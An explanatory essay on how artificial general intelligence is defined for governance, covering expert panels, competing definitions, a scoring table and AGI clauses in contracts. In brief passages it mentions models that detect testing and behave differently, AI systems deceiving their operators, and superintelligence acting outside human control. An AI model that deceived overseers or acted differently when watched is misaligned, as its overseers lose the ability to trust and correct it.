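# Defining Artificial General Intelligence for Governance and Asking Expert Panels Which Issues Matter

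## Background: AGI, governance and the use of expert panels

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks about as well as people, or better. Some of the largest AI companies are openly trying to build it, and governments and international bodies have begun to discuss how to control it, but people use the term to mean different things. Anyone who wants to govern AGI therefore has to define it precisely enough for a court, a regulator or a survey respondent to tell whether a given system qualifies. They also have to choose which questions most need answers from a very long list of possible worries, usually before anyone has seen the system they worry about. Many turn to panels of experts for help with that choice. The Millennium Project, a network of futures researchers (people who study how the long-term future might unfold)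 led by Jerome Glenn, has run an expert-panel study on AGI since 2022.

### The basic terms

Narrow AI does one job, or a few very similar ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, gives the examples of ranking web search results, classifying animal species and playing chess. Glenn's *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* lists more than a dozen fields in which narrow systems already beat people, including predicting how proteins fold. One of the programs on that list, DeepMind's AlphaZero, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against a copy of itself, and within three days it could beat the program that had defeated the human champions. Since narrow systems can already outperform people, AGI is distinguished from them by its breadth.

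General-purpose AI has some of that breadth. The term covers models that can perform many different tasks, such as writing text, producing images and operating a computer, and today's chatbots all qualify. It sets no standard for how well the model must do them, so lawyers and assessors can conveniently apply it without first deciding how a machine compares with a person. European Union (EU) law uses the term, and so do Bengio and colleagues. Glenn warns against confusing it with AGI. He gives the example of Gato, a DeepMind network that could perform 604 tasks, from playing Atari games to stacking blocks with a robot arm. He still placed it in a grey area between narrow and general.

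The term AGI adds a comparison with people. Bengio and colleagues define AGI in their glossary as a hypothetical system that "equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks". Much of this wording is open to argument, including which people are meant and how many tasks count as "almost all", so writers have split the term. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay against building the most powerful systems, distinguishes between weak AGI at the level of an average person, partial AGI at expert level, and full AGI, which would do everything the most capable people do without help.

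Some authors define superintelligence only as AI that far exceeds human abilities. The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023) adds independence, defining a superintelligence as an AGI that has developed its own purposes and strategies outside human understanding or control. If ability is the only criterion, a superintelligence might still obey its owners, and a government could in principle regulate it through them. The Millennium Project's definition rules this out, so any rules have to take effect earlier, while AGI is still under human direction. The study therefore concerns the transition from narrow to general AI.

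The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study of AI agents, which are programs that plan and act toward a goal with little supervision. In that study, the length of software tasks that leading agents could complete doubled every four to seven months. By the time the report appeared in July 2026, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a 2,500-question test built to be hard for general-purpose models, had risen from 8% to 45% in 16 months.

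Whether this amounts to AGI depends on the definition. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for former presidents of the UN General Assembly, Glenn (2026) now divides AGI into early, middle and later stages. He says of the early stage that "some say we have achieved AGI".

### What governance covers

In this field, "governance" covers more than law. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review of the field's vocabulary, applies the term to local and global norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that affect how people research, develop, deploy or use AI.

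Laws are the most familiar part of governance. The EU, for example, will require providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Treaties bind states to one another, but none exists for AGI. The Millennium Project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence* points out that AGI has no agreed international framework like those for nuclear energy and civil aviation. Standards are technical documents that describe how to do something properly. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run a joint subcommittee on AI, led by the United States and China. Glenn, who votes in a parallel standards group, complained that this work looked only at narrow AI.

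Companies also write rules for themselves. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a "Frontier AI Safety Framework" in 2025. In these documents, developers promise particular precautions once their models reach particular levels of ability. Most such commitments remain voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have started to make some of them legal requirements. The United Nations panel adds that the developers choose the thresholds themselves, with no standard evaluation or outside check.

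Each of these instruments needs a defined scope. A company framework can set its scope with a list of dangerous abilities, while a treaty on AGI would need a definition of AGI.

### Three jobs for a definition

A definition of AGI can name a research goal that gives people a direction. It can serve as a trigger, which is a condition in a law or contract that changes someone's rights or duties once it is met. It can also fix what a survey question is about, so that everyone who answers has the same event in mind. Wording that suits one of these purposes can fail badly at another. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* similarly distinguishes between defining AI to build it, to study it and to regulate it. The review collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and recommends asking what a definition is for, but does not say which is best.

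OpenAI's mission statement describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is clear enough for a research goal, since engineers can work toward it without an exact threshold. In a contract, the parties would have to agree whether "most" refers to hours, wages or occupations, and whether a system must actually do the work or only be able to. Otherwise, they could argue for dates years apart for when AGI was achieved.

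A trigger needs a criterion that outsiders can check. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes press reports that OpenAI and Microsoft signed an agreement in 2023 under which OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. Accountants can check that figure far more easily than "most economically valuable work", but it would be a strange research goal. A company might reach it with a very popular narrow product, and a laboratory that built a machine with every human intellectual skill and gave it away might never reach it.

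Metaculus, a site where people predict the dates of future events, needs a definition of AGI that lets it declare a question settled. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) describes the site's checklist for the first AGI. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, across text, images and audio. It must also have the robotic skill to assemble a model car and score highly on difficult cognitive tests. Forecasters can disagree about when this will happen while agreeing on what would count. The checklist would be easy to avoid as a legal trigger, because a developer who never gave its system a robot arm would never meet the condition, even if the system were very good at breaking into computer networks.

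Lawmakers have made this kind of mistake with simpler terms than AGI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls it "governance misspecification", in which a rule's wording stands in for what its drafters care about and then stops matching it. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a high-performance computer as one above 195 million theoretical operations per second. Chips improved so fast that officials had to revise the figure six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing weapons of mass destruction "in orbit", and the Soviet Union developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them in orbit. Both terms failed even though they were much easier to measure than "human-level", and a definition of AGI also has to keep up with changing technology.

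According to the review, AGI is therefore probably not a good basis for legal duties, and terms based on specific dangerous abilities are more promising. The review argues that "AGI" is still a useful word in public debate. Leading laboratories say they are trying to build AGI, and using the word helps the public ask whether it wants them to, even if the laboratories turn out to be wrong about what they can achieve.

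### Why governments and researchers ask experts

People who draft rules for AGI have no record comparable to the past crashes that aviation regulators study or the trial results that medicines regulators read. AGI does not exist yet or, on the loosest definitions, has only just arrived. No country has licensed an AGI system, shut one down or inspected a foreign one, so nobody can judge from experience which of these measures work.

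Even for AI already on sale, the evidence is weaker than benchmark scores suggest. The United Nations panel reports that the companies being evaluated design most of the safety tests, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Models may have memorised published answers. Some can recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for solid evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Expert judgement lets governments act on something better than a guess while the evidence is still coming in.

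The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023) estimates that reaching international agreements, designing a governance system and starting to put it into effect would together take about ten years. Some developers at the time thought AGI was possible within ten years too, so the project argued for asking about governance immediately. It acknowledges the objection that early rules could stifle the technology. By May 2026, Glenn's slides estimated that an AGI able to rewrite its own code and improve itself was two to five years away. If both estimates are right, a treaty process that began today would finish after such an AGI arrived, and experts would do better to spend their time on measures that governments can adopt faster.

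Expert forecasts of AI progress are not reliable. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad well before many experts had predicted, and Bengio and colleagues conclude that general-purpose AI has improved faster than many experts anticipated. The dates a panel predicts therefore deserve particular suspicion. There seems less reason to discount its views on which problems are serious and how a licensing scheme might fail, because these draw on experience with other technologies and institutions. The relevant experience also differs from question to question. Someone who trains large models, for example, may know little about enforcing treaties.

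Expert elicitation means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure so that a researcher can compare and combine them. The panel is the group of experts who answer. The question set is the list of issues or questions the researcher gives them. It limits the results because panellists cannot rate an unlisted issue unless the survey lets them add one. A Delphi study is a form of elicitation in which panellists answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own.

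Other expert panels write reports together. The United Nations panel's 40 members published a single text that represents "a broad consensus", though no member has to endorse every detail. Readers cannot tell how many members held each view. The choice of members matters too. Glenn's slides include a comment, which he attributes to the panel's co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, that the panel had no working group on AGI and that most members worried more about present harms, inequality and human rights. According to the same comment, the panel's report would mention deception by AI systems but leave out loss of control as a possible consequence. The published report does link the two, in a single clause. The report is mainly about general-purpose AI, so readers need other sources for expert views on governing AGI in particular.

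In Phase 1 of its study of AGI governance, The Millennium Project gathered the views of 55 AI leaders from the United States, China, the United Kingdom, the EU, Canada and Russia on 22 questions. According to the project's *Future AI* (2026), 335 people from 65 countries took part in Phase 2, an online Delphi study that produced 41 potential requirements for governing AGI and five models of international governance, and five authors wrote scenarios that run to 2035 for Phase 3. Only Phase 2 is expert elicitation in the strict sense. In Phase 1, some leaders answered whichever questions they liked, in interviews or in writing, and the project took the views of others from statements they had already made online.

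## What different definitions of AGI measure

Almost every definition of AGI describes a broad system that matches people at something, but definitions differ on what it must match them at. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts definitions by what they count as the achievement. Some researchers count performance over a wide range of tasks, some count paid work, and others count mental abilities or how efficiently a system learns. The Millennium Project's definition adds autonomy and the ability to edit one's own code. An economist who counts paid work and a psychologist who counts mental abilities could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

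### Levels of performance and generality

Google DeepMind's *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades AI systems on a scale instead of setting a single threshold. It grades a system by its performance, meaning how well it does a task compared with people, and by its generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. Generality has only two grades. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help.

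Performance has five levels above ordinary software. An Emerging system equals or slightly beats an unskilled person. A Competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an Expert system reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and an Exceptional system reaches the 99th. A Superhuman system beats everyone. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is Superhuman but narrow. A system that was both Superhuman and general would be a superintelligence.

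Morris and colleagues compare a system with adults who have the relevant skill. To rate its written English, for instance, they would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd gives a practical reason for comparing systems with specialists: employers do not fill most jobs with people picked at random.

A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so they rated these systems Emerging AGI. They think Competent AGI best matches most older ideas of AGI.

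The word "most" is the weak point in Morris and colleagues' definition. A system might outperform 99% of mathematicians and programmers but be unable to remember on Tuesday what a user taught it on Monday. Its level would depend on how many tasks need long-term memory and how many tasks a system may fail, and Morris and colleagues don't specify either number. They expect the required share of tasks to be very high but below 100%, since people's abilities are uneven too. They don't publish a list of tasks, because nobody can write down everything a general intelligence might do, and propose a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. Developers would find it hard to train a system to pass a changing test, but two careful assessors could give the same system different levels.

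The researchers Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also criticised the scale for treating breadth as a yes-or-no matter, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026). They proposed five grades of generality, based on how many different tasks an agent has mastered. These grades would help classify systems that are broader than a chess program but narrower than a person.

Morris and colleagues leave autonomy out of their definition of AGI and rate it on a separate scale, from a person doing everything to a fully autonomous agent, because people can choose to use a very capable system only as a tool. For the same reason, they would judge a system by what it could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it. A law that kept AI out of hospitals would therefore not affect whether a medical system counted as AGI.

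### Economically valuable work

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that beat people at "most economically valuable work". Applying this definition would require a list of all paid work, a weight for each kind, and a fair comparison between the system and the workers who do it now. The standard is high because the system is compared with people doing the jobs they are paid for. Morris and colleagues place it at about their Exceptional level, two levels above Competent.

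The definition appeals to governments, which care about AGI largely because of what it might do to jobs. But economic value is a poor guide to intelligence. Morris and colleagues point out that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear price. Aguilera Briones adds that a system can displace a worker simply because it is cheaper, even if it doesn't think as well. Machines also tend to lower the price of whatever they do well, so the list of valuable work would change while people were still using it to measure the machines.

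Physical work is the hardest case. A system that could do all office work but no physical work would pass or fail depending on the weight given to office work in the total. Morris and colleagues take OpenAI's closure of its robotics research division in 2021 as a sign that the company did not mean to include physical work, but the wording of OpenAI's definition does not exclude it.

### A profile of cognitive abilities

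Psychologists have long had their own definition of general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that the AI debate has mostly gone on without it. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to connect the debate to psychology. They define AGI as AI that at least matches the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult, meaning both the range of that person's abilities and their skill in each. They took the details from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which classifies human abilities by which tests people tend to do well or badly on together. Most major individually administered intelligence tests now follow this theory, at least implicitly.

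Hendrycks and colleagues took ten broad abilities from this theory, gave each a weight of 10%, and divided each into narrower abilities with example tasks. A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. One memory task is to recall, unprompted, a preference the user stated in an earlier session. One reasoning task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting test, in which the test-taker has to work out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong". There is no fixed dataset, so anyone can pose tasks of the kind described and grade the answers, using whatever good tests exist at the time.

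| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

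GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4, with most of the gain in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. Its score for storing new memories did not rise. Four of the ten retrieval points are for avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact, and GPT-5 got none of them.

Hendrycks and colleagues' method gives no extra credit for superhuman mathematics. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in October 2025, so a later model that proves new theorems would score no higher in that subject. This is deliberate, because they want to measure the abilities of one educated person, not the combined expertise of all educated people. They acknowledge, however, that a score of 100% means mastery of everything tested, which is more than having a college degree. Many graduates would presumably score lower.

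Adding up the points causes another problem, which Hendrycks and colleagues raise themselves: a system could score 90% while unable to store any new memory, and it would be severely impaired. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) changes the arithmetic so that a strength in one area compensates less for a weakness in another. Let $x_i$ be the share of the available points that a model earns on ability $i$. A general form of the average is

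$$S_p = \left(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and GPT-5 gets 57%. With $p = 1/2$ it gets about 49%. As $p$ approaches zero, the formula becomes a geometric mean, in which a single zero makes the whole score zero, so GPT-5 gets 0%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* combines results over a range of values of $p$ and arrives at about 24%. The ten grades are the same in every case. The scores differ only because of a decision about whether strong abilities can make up for missing memory, which no test of the model can settle.

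*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a newer paper from Google DeepMind, proposes ten "faculties", such as attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and does not combine them into a total score. Testers would give the same unpublished tasks to a system and to a large sample of people, then report the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost anyone in it.

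The sample would represent adults with at least an upper secondary education. Morris and two of her co-authors on the levels also worked on this paper, but it compares systems with a broad cross-section of adults instead of skilled ones. Beating the median adult at reading a contract is much easier than beating the median lawyer. A system might therefore look human-level on the newer framework and fall short on the older one, although both come from the same laboratory. Burnell and colleagues have not yet graded any real system, and their example profiles describe hypothetical ones. They think existing tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition leave large gaps.

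### Efficiency in learning new skills

As Aguilera Briones summarises the view of AI researcher François Chollet, intelligence is how efficiently a system acquires skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Chollet thinks it should not be measured by counting what the system can already do. A model that plays chess well after seeing a million games has shown skill, but his definition is meant to capture the ability a person shows by learning to play passably in an afternoon.

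François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are small visual puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few examples. They are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memory or brute force. Applying his definition properly requires puzzles the system has never seen and a record of how much data or computing it used, since a system that tries millions of answers has not learned efficiently. The comparison group is ordinary people facing an unfamiliar puzzle. The best entry in the 2025 competition solved 24% of the private puzzles.

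That figure is for the second version of the test. Its makers replaced the first after some systems beat it by using a lot of computing power. Aguilera Briones credits them with announcing and explaining the change, but notes that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable, which makes it hard to track progress over several years.

Chollet's approach works poorly for a system that rarely needs to learn. A model that already knew nearly all of medicine, law and engineering but learned new things slowly could do much of the work of those professions, and cause much of the disruption that people expect from AGI, yet score poorly. It is also unclear whether skill at one family of abstract puzzles indicates much about learning in general. Defenders reply that the puzzles vary a lot and that people find them easy, so failure shows a real gap.

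### Autonomy and self-modification

The Millennium Project defines AGI as "a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its code, and act autonomously". These abilities are meant to let it tackle new and complex problems with new and complex strategies that are as good as or better than people's. Unlike Morris and colleagues, the project makes autonomy part of the definition.

An assessor would have to check whether the system retains what it learns, whether it can change its own program, how long it works without instructions, and how good its strategies are on unfamiliar problems. The project does not specify whose strategies set the standard, which could be those of an average person, an expert or a whole research institute. In the project's report, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggests one test: putting the system in a sufficiently complex simulation to see whether it can solve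 novel problems.

The project's definition requires an AGI to be able to edit its own code, which is unusual because people cannot rewrite their own brains. Ben Goertzel, who runs the AI company SingularityNET, told the project that a roughly human-level AGI would be able to rewrite and improve itself, and might soon become a superintelligence, but he did not make this ability part of the definition. Hendrycks and colleagues separate self-improvement from AGI, using the name "Recursive AI" for a system that can carry out all of AI research and development without human help. They say that such strategically important systems could arrive before or after AGI.

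The project's definition suits its purpose of getting rules in place before a superintelligence develops, which the project expects to happen through self-improvement. But a model that outperforms people at every intellectual task may not be AGI in the project's sense if its owner denies it access to its own code and makes it stop for approval at every step. It would become AGI when the owner changed those settings, and regulators would want to know about it well before then.

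*Keep the Future Human* also requires full autonomy, but only for the highest of its three grades. Limited autonomy is enough for the "partial" grade, and the essay suggests that OpenAI's o3 model, equipped with tools, might already have qualified for it in mathematics, programming and some sciences. A system whose owner kept it under close control would still receive a grade.

### The claim that language models already qualify

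Chen, Belkin and two colleagues at the University of California San Diego think AGI is already here. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment published in *Nature* in February 2026, they define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities. They use familiar cases, above all human beings, to decide what is sufficient.

They first set aside several requirements for AGI. Erika Johnson reports in the university's account of the comment that they do not demand perfection, since experts make mistakes, or mastery of every subject, since nobody has it. They do not require a body either. The physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and nobody doubted his intelligence. They also leave out autonomy, speed and profitability.

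Chen and colleagues then sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest covers basic literacy and conversation good enough to pass a Turing test, the middle covers gold-medal results in academic olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields and competent creative work, and the top covers revolutionary scientific discoveries. The four academics judge that leading models meet the lower two tiers, and they argue that the top one cannot be a requirement because very few people meet it. In another study at the same university in March 2025, judges in a Turing test identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Chen and colleagues conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, current language models have it too.

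This is a good objection to Morris and colleagues' levels. Nobody is as good as the median lawyer, the median chemist and the median translator at once, so no individual person meets the standard for Competent AGI. The objection is weaker against Hendrycks and colleagues, whose standard is meant to be a single educated adult, and who found that GPT-5 failed at things nearly every adult can do, such as remembering yesterday's conversation.

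Critics replied on several grounds. In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue that Chen and colleagues mistake high scores on benchmarks, which developers can often game, for flexibility in the real world. The blog New Savanna (2026) quotes Capraro's shorter version, that doing well on a benchmark is different from coping with novelty. This is the most useful reply, because people can test it. Some evidence now counts against it. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics, and the models cannot have memorised those answers. But mathematics is an unusually tidy field, and a model could do original work there and still cope badly in an unfamiliar office.

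In *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) objects to treating people and language models as two black boxes to be judged by their outputs, because engineers built the models and know that they work by predicting the next piece of text. Vannacci argues that this principle already explains the models' behaviour, so we need not add intelligence to the explanation. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the known mechanism cannot fully explain. It is hard to see how any computer program could meet this condition, since its mechanism always accounts for what it does. If neuroscientists one day explained the brain completely, the same reasoning would also seem to imply that people do not count as intelligent.

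Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat a language model's text as evidence of thought, because engineers design these models to produce text that looks like the product of thought. This is a problem for the Turing test, because a developer can train a model to seem human. It is much less of a problem for tests whose results can be checked independently. Salvaggio accepts that code either runs or does not, and much of what Chen and colleagues put in their middle tier can be checked in a similar way.

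### GPT-6 Astra under each definition

OpenAI introduced its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company described it as able to operate computers, write software and do cybersecurity, scientific and other professional work, according to the Free Press Journal's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the launch the start of the "AGI era". Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote "AGI has arrived", according to Revell (2026) in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*. TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares 'AGI has arrived'* criticised him for having made such a declaration before. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions".

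With a definition, the claim becomes possible to check, though the answer varies.

| Definition | Is GPT-6 Astra AGI? | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Levels of performance (Morris and colleagues) | Emerging AGI at least; Competent AGI is open to dispute | Which tasks count, and how many it may fail |
| Economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Undecided | How much physical work counts, and whether it beats workers without supervision |
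| Cognitive profile (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No, unless it has closed every gap that GPT-5 had | Memory, hallucination, speed, vision |
| Learning efficiency (Chollet) | Undecided | Results on unseen puzzles, and the computing used to get them |
| Learning, self-editing and autonomy (The Millennium Project) | Probably not, as sold to customers | What "edit its code" means, and what access OpenAI allows |
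| Breadth and depth (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | Nothing further; earlier models already qualified |

The levels give the least settled result. Morris and colleagues still listed Competent AGI as "not yet achieved" when they revised their paper in September 2025, but their assessment of leading models dates from September 2023, three years before Astra. The consultancy Forrester is more generous in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. It accuses independent critics of moving the goalposts toward superintelligence, and singles out Marcus. He helped write the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, then turned to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look to Forrester more like superintelligence than AGI. If Forrester is right, Marcus has changed definitions, but a critic who kept to the Hendrycks definition could still have doubted Huang.

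On the cognitive profile, Astra would need to score 43 points higher than GPT-5. Perfect marks on nine abilities and nothing for memory storage would bring it to 90%. Whether it has long-term memory depends partly on what counts as the system. Many AI products store notes in a file or search engine and look them up later. Hendrycks and colleagues call feeding a model very long texts a "capability contortion" because it covers up a missing ability, and they take the same view of external search. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they concede that this is a little like judging a person more intelligent for having a calculator. An Astra with a good note-taking tool could therefore lack long-term memory under Hendrycks and colleagues' method but have it under Burnell and colleagues'.

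The Millennium Project's wording also leaves unclear what counts as part of Astra. A model like Astra consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and ordinary software that lets it use tools. If "its code" means the software, a model that writes programs could edit it as soon as someone gave it permission. If it means the weights, which hold the model's abilities, the system would have to retrain itself, and that takes computing power on a scale that only its owner can provide. Under either reading, the result depends on what OpenAI allows as well as on what Astra can do.

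Every use of Astra that OpenAI lists happens on a computer. If the paid work covered by the Charter includes physical jobs, they would count heavily against Astra. If it does not, Astra would have to outperform people at most office jobs. A launch announcement cannot establish that. It would take a job-by-job comparison, with Astra working on its own.

### Whether to keep the term

*Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* argues that the field should give up AGI as a guiding aim, and it collects definitions of the term that differ widely. One requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to human intelligence. Another requires an AI that performs all human cognitive skills better than the smartest humans. Years of progress might separate systems that meet these two definitions, but both would be called AGI.

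Aguilera Briones describes the strongest version of this position. People disagree about AGI because they value different abilities and want different futures, so even perfect measurements would not settle the dispute. On this view, a laboratory that adopts one definition as its goal has chosen which abilities are worth building, and the scientific-sounding term hides that choice. Salvaggio thinks the term also misleads the public. People who hear "general intelligence" may assume that a system knows things in the way they do and trust it with decisions that need judgement, so he recommends describing what each machine does instead.

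Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as "like a moment in time" and expected people to disagree about even the year it arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. This matters for governance because a rule that takes effect when AGI arrives needs an identifiable moment of arrival. Hendrycks and colleagues also define a "Pandemic AI" that can engineer and produce new pathogens and a "Cyberwarfare AI" that can attack power grids, either of which could come before AGI. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* favors regulating such abilities directly.

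Morris and colleagues want to keep the term AGI because the field uses it to state goals, make predictions and think about risk. Their levels are meant to make it more precise, and they link each level to different risks. They expect most of the harm below the Expert level to come from people misusing AI. They associate the Expert level with widespread job losses, and the Exceptional level and above with the most extreme dangers, such as a system that deceives its operators in pursuit of a badly specified goal. A government that watched only for a single event called AGI would prepare too late for the earlier risks.

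Another reason to keep a term for breadth is that a list of dangerous abilities covers only the ones its drafters thought of. Morris and colleagues note that people often associate AGI with capabilities that developers did not anticipate, and a very general system is more likely to have some that are missing from the list. Most people who use the term seriously want it both to warn of unlisted abilities and to determine the date AGI arrived, but it seems well suited only to the first purpose.

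### Who writes, certifies and revises a definition

If evidence cannot determine which definition of AGI to use, someone chooses one. Aguilera Briones's DAF-AGI framework, published as a preprint in 2026, is a procedure for examining that choice.

It has two parts. In the first, an assessor gives a definition a low, partial or high grade on each of five criteria:

- whether competent people could agree on the result of a test;
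- whether breadth is part of the definition;
- whether the definition is explicit about autonomy;
- whether it specifies the standard or the people for comparison;
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

The assessor never adds up the grades, because a total would hide the disagreements. The second part is an ungraded audit, in which the assessor records who wrote the definition, who gains from a particular verdict, who certifies that a system has met the definition, whether outsiders can check or appeal that decision, and who may change the definition and what they must disclose when they do.

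The cognitive profile and Chollet's learning efficiency score highest across the five criteria, with high grades for testability, breadth and comparison group. DeepMind's levels get high grades for breadth and explicitness about autonomy, but only partial grades on the other criteria. OpenAI's Charter gets a partial grade on all five. The loosest approach, which accepts any set of tasks on which a system beats people, gets one partial grade and four low ones.

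Aguilera Briones then tested a typical claim that he wrote himself: current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, only the loosest approach could certify the claim. It failed under the cognitive profile, which also uses a well-educated adult for comparison but requires the system to match that adult on every ability. Anyone who says a system is "better than an educated adult" therefore has to specify whether they mean better at many things or at least as good at everything.

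The audit's results sometimes contradict the grades. A nonprofit prize organization runs the ARC-AGI tests, with public versions and disclosed incentives, but their creators still largely control what goes into them. Hendrycks and colleagues borrowed a theory that psychologists had developed long before the dispute, but chose the weights and adapted the tasks themselves. DeepMind wrote the levels, published them openly and remains involved in choosing benchmarks for them, while building systems that the levels would rate. OpenAI and Microsoft have changed their partnership's arrangements for declaring AGI more than once. These facts show who could bias a verdict, not that any verdict is wrong.

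For countries without leading AI companies, Aguilera Briones thinks the audit matters more than the grades. He calls them "definition-takers" because they buy and regulate AI according to thresholds that others wrote and can rewrite. He wants their governments to have enough expertise to dispute a borrowed definition, check for themselves whether a system meets it, and refuse later changes, rather than each invent their own. Building that expertise is much cheaper than building a large model, but it requires specialists whom many governments lack.

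The Millennium Project wrote its definition of AGI for a single study and did not appoint anyone to certify that a system qualifies, which is reasonable for a questionnaire. A treaty that copied the wording would need an inspector with access to the system's code and a rule about who could amend the text.

The grades deserve less weight than the questions. Aguilera Briones alone chose, grouped and graded the definitions and wrote the claim he tested, and he says nobody has checked whether other assessors would give the same grades. He also discloses that his career would benefit if governments took up his ideas about sovereignty over technology.

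## Definitions of AGI in contracts and laws

### What a trigger needs

When a definition of AGI determines who owns a technology or who goes to prison, people will hire lawyers to dispute its wording. A contract or law that depends on such a definition therefore needs a condition that outsiders can observe, ideally before any harm occurs. The party it binds should not be able to deliberately stay just short of the condition, or to meet it early when that is more advantageous. The contract or law must also specify who decides when a system qualifies.

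*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome*, a LessWrong post by the lawyer Katalina Hernández (2025), takes nuclear controls as its model. Inspectors work with a "significant quantity" of plutonium, 8 kilograms, which is roughly the amount needed to make a bomb, and they can weigh plutonium long before anyone builds a weapon. Nobody has found a comparable quantity for AGI, so the definitions in contracts and bills rely on criteria that either can't be measured or can't be measured before AGI is built.

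### The Microsoft–OpenAI agreement

The best-documented AGI trigger was in a private contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. When Microsoft invested in July 2019, OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. It planned to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights would stop at AGI, so the earlier AGI arrived, the more OpenAI stood to gain and Microsoft to lose. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the clause's wording through OpenAI's announcements. Willison thinks the definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter was too vague for such an agreement.

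In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and Microsoft's 2023 agreement defined AGI as systems able to generate about $100 billion in profits. That figure was the maximum total that OpenAI's earliest investors could claim, so the clause worked somewhat like a loan that ends once the lender can expect full repayment. This is a sensible bargain between a company and its backer, but the test is less exact than it appears. Accountants can check profits that a company has made, but the ability to generate profits is a forecast, and OpenAI could have tried to declare AGI based on an optimistic business plan.

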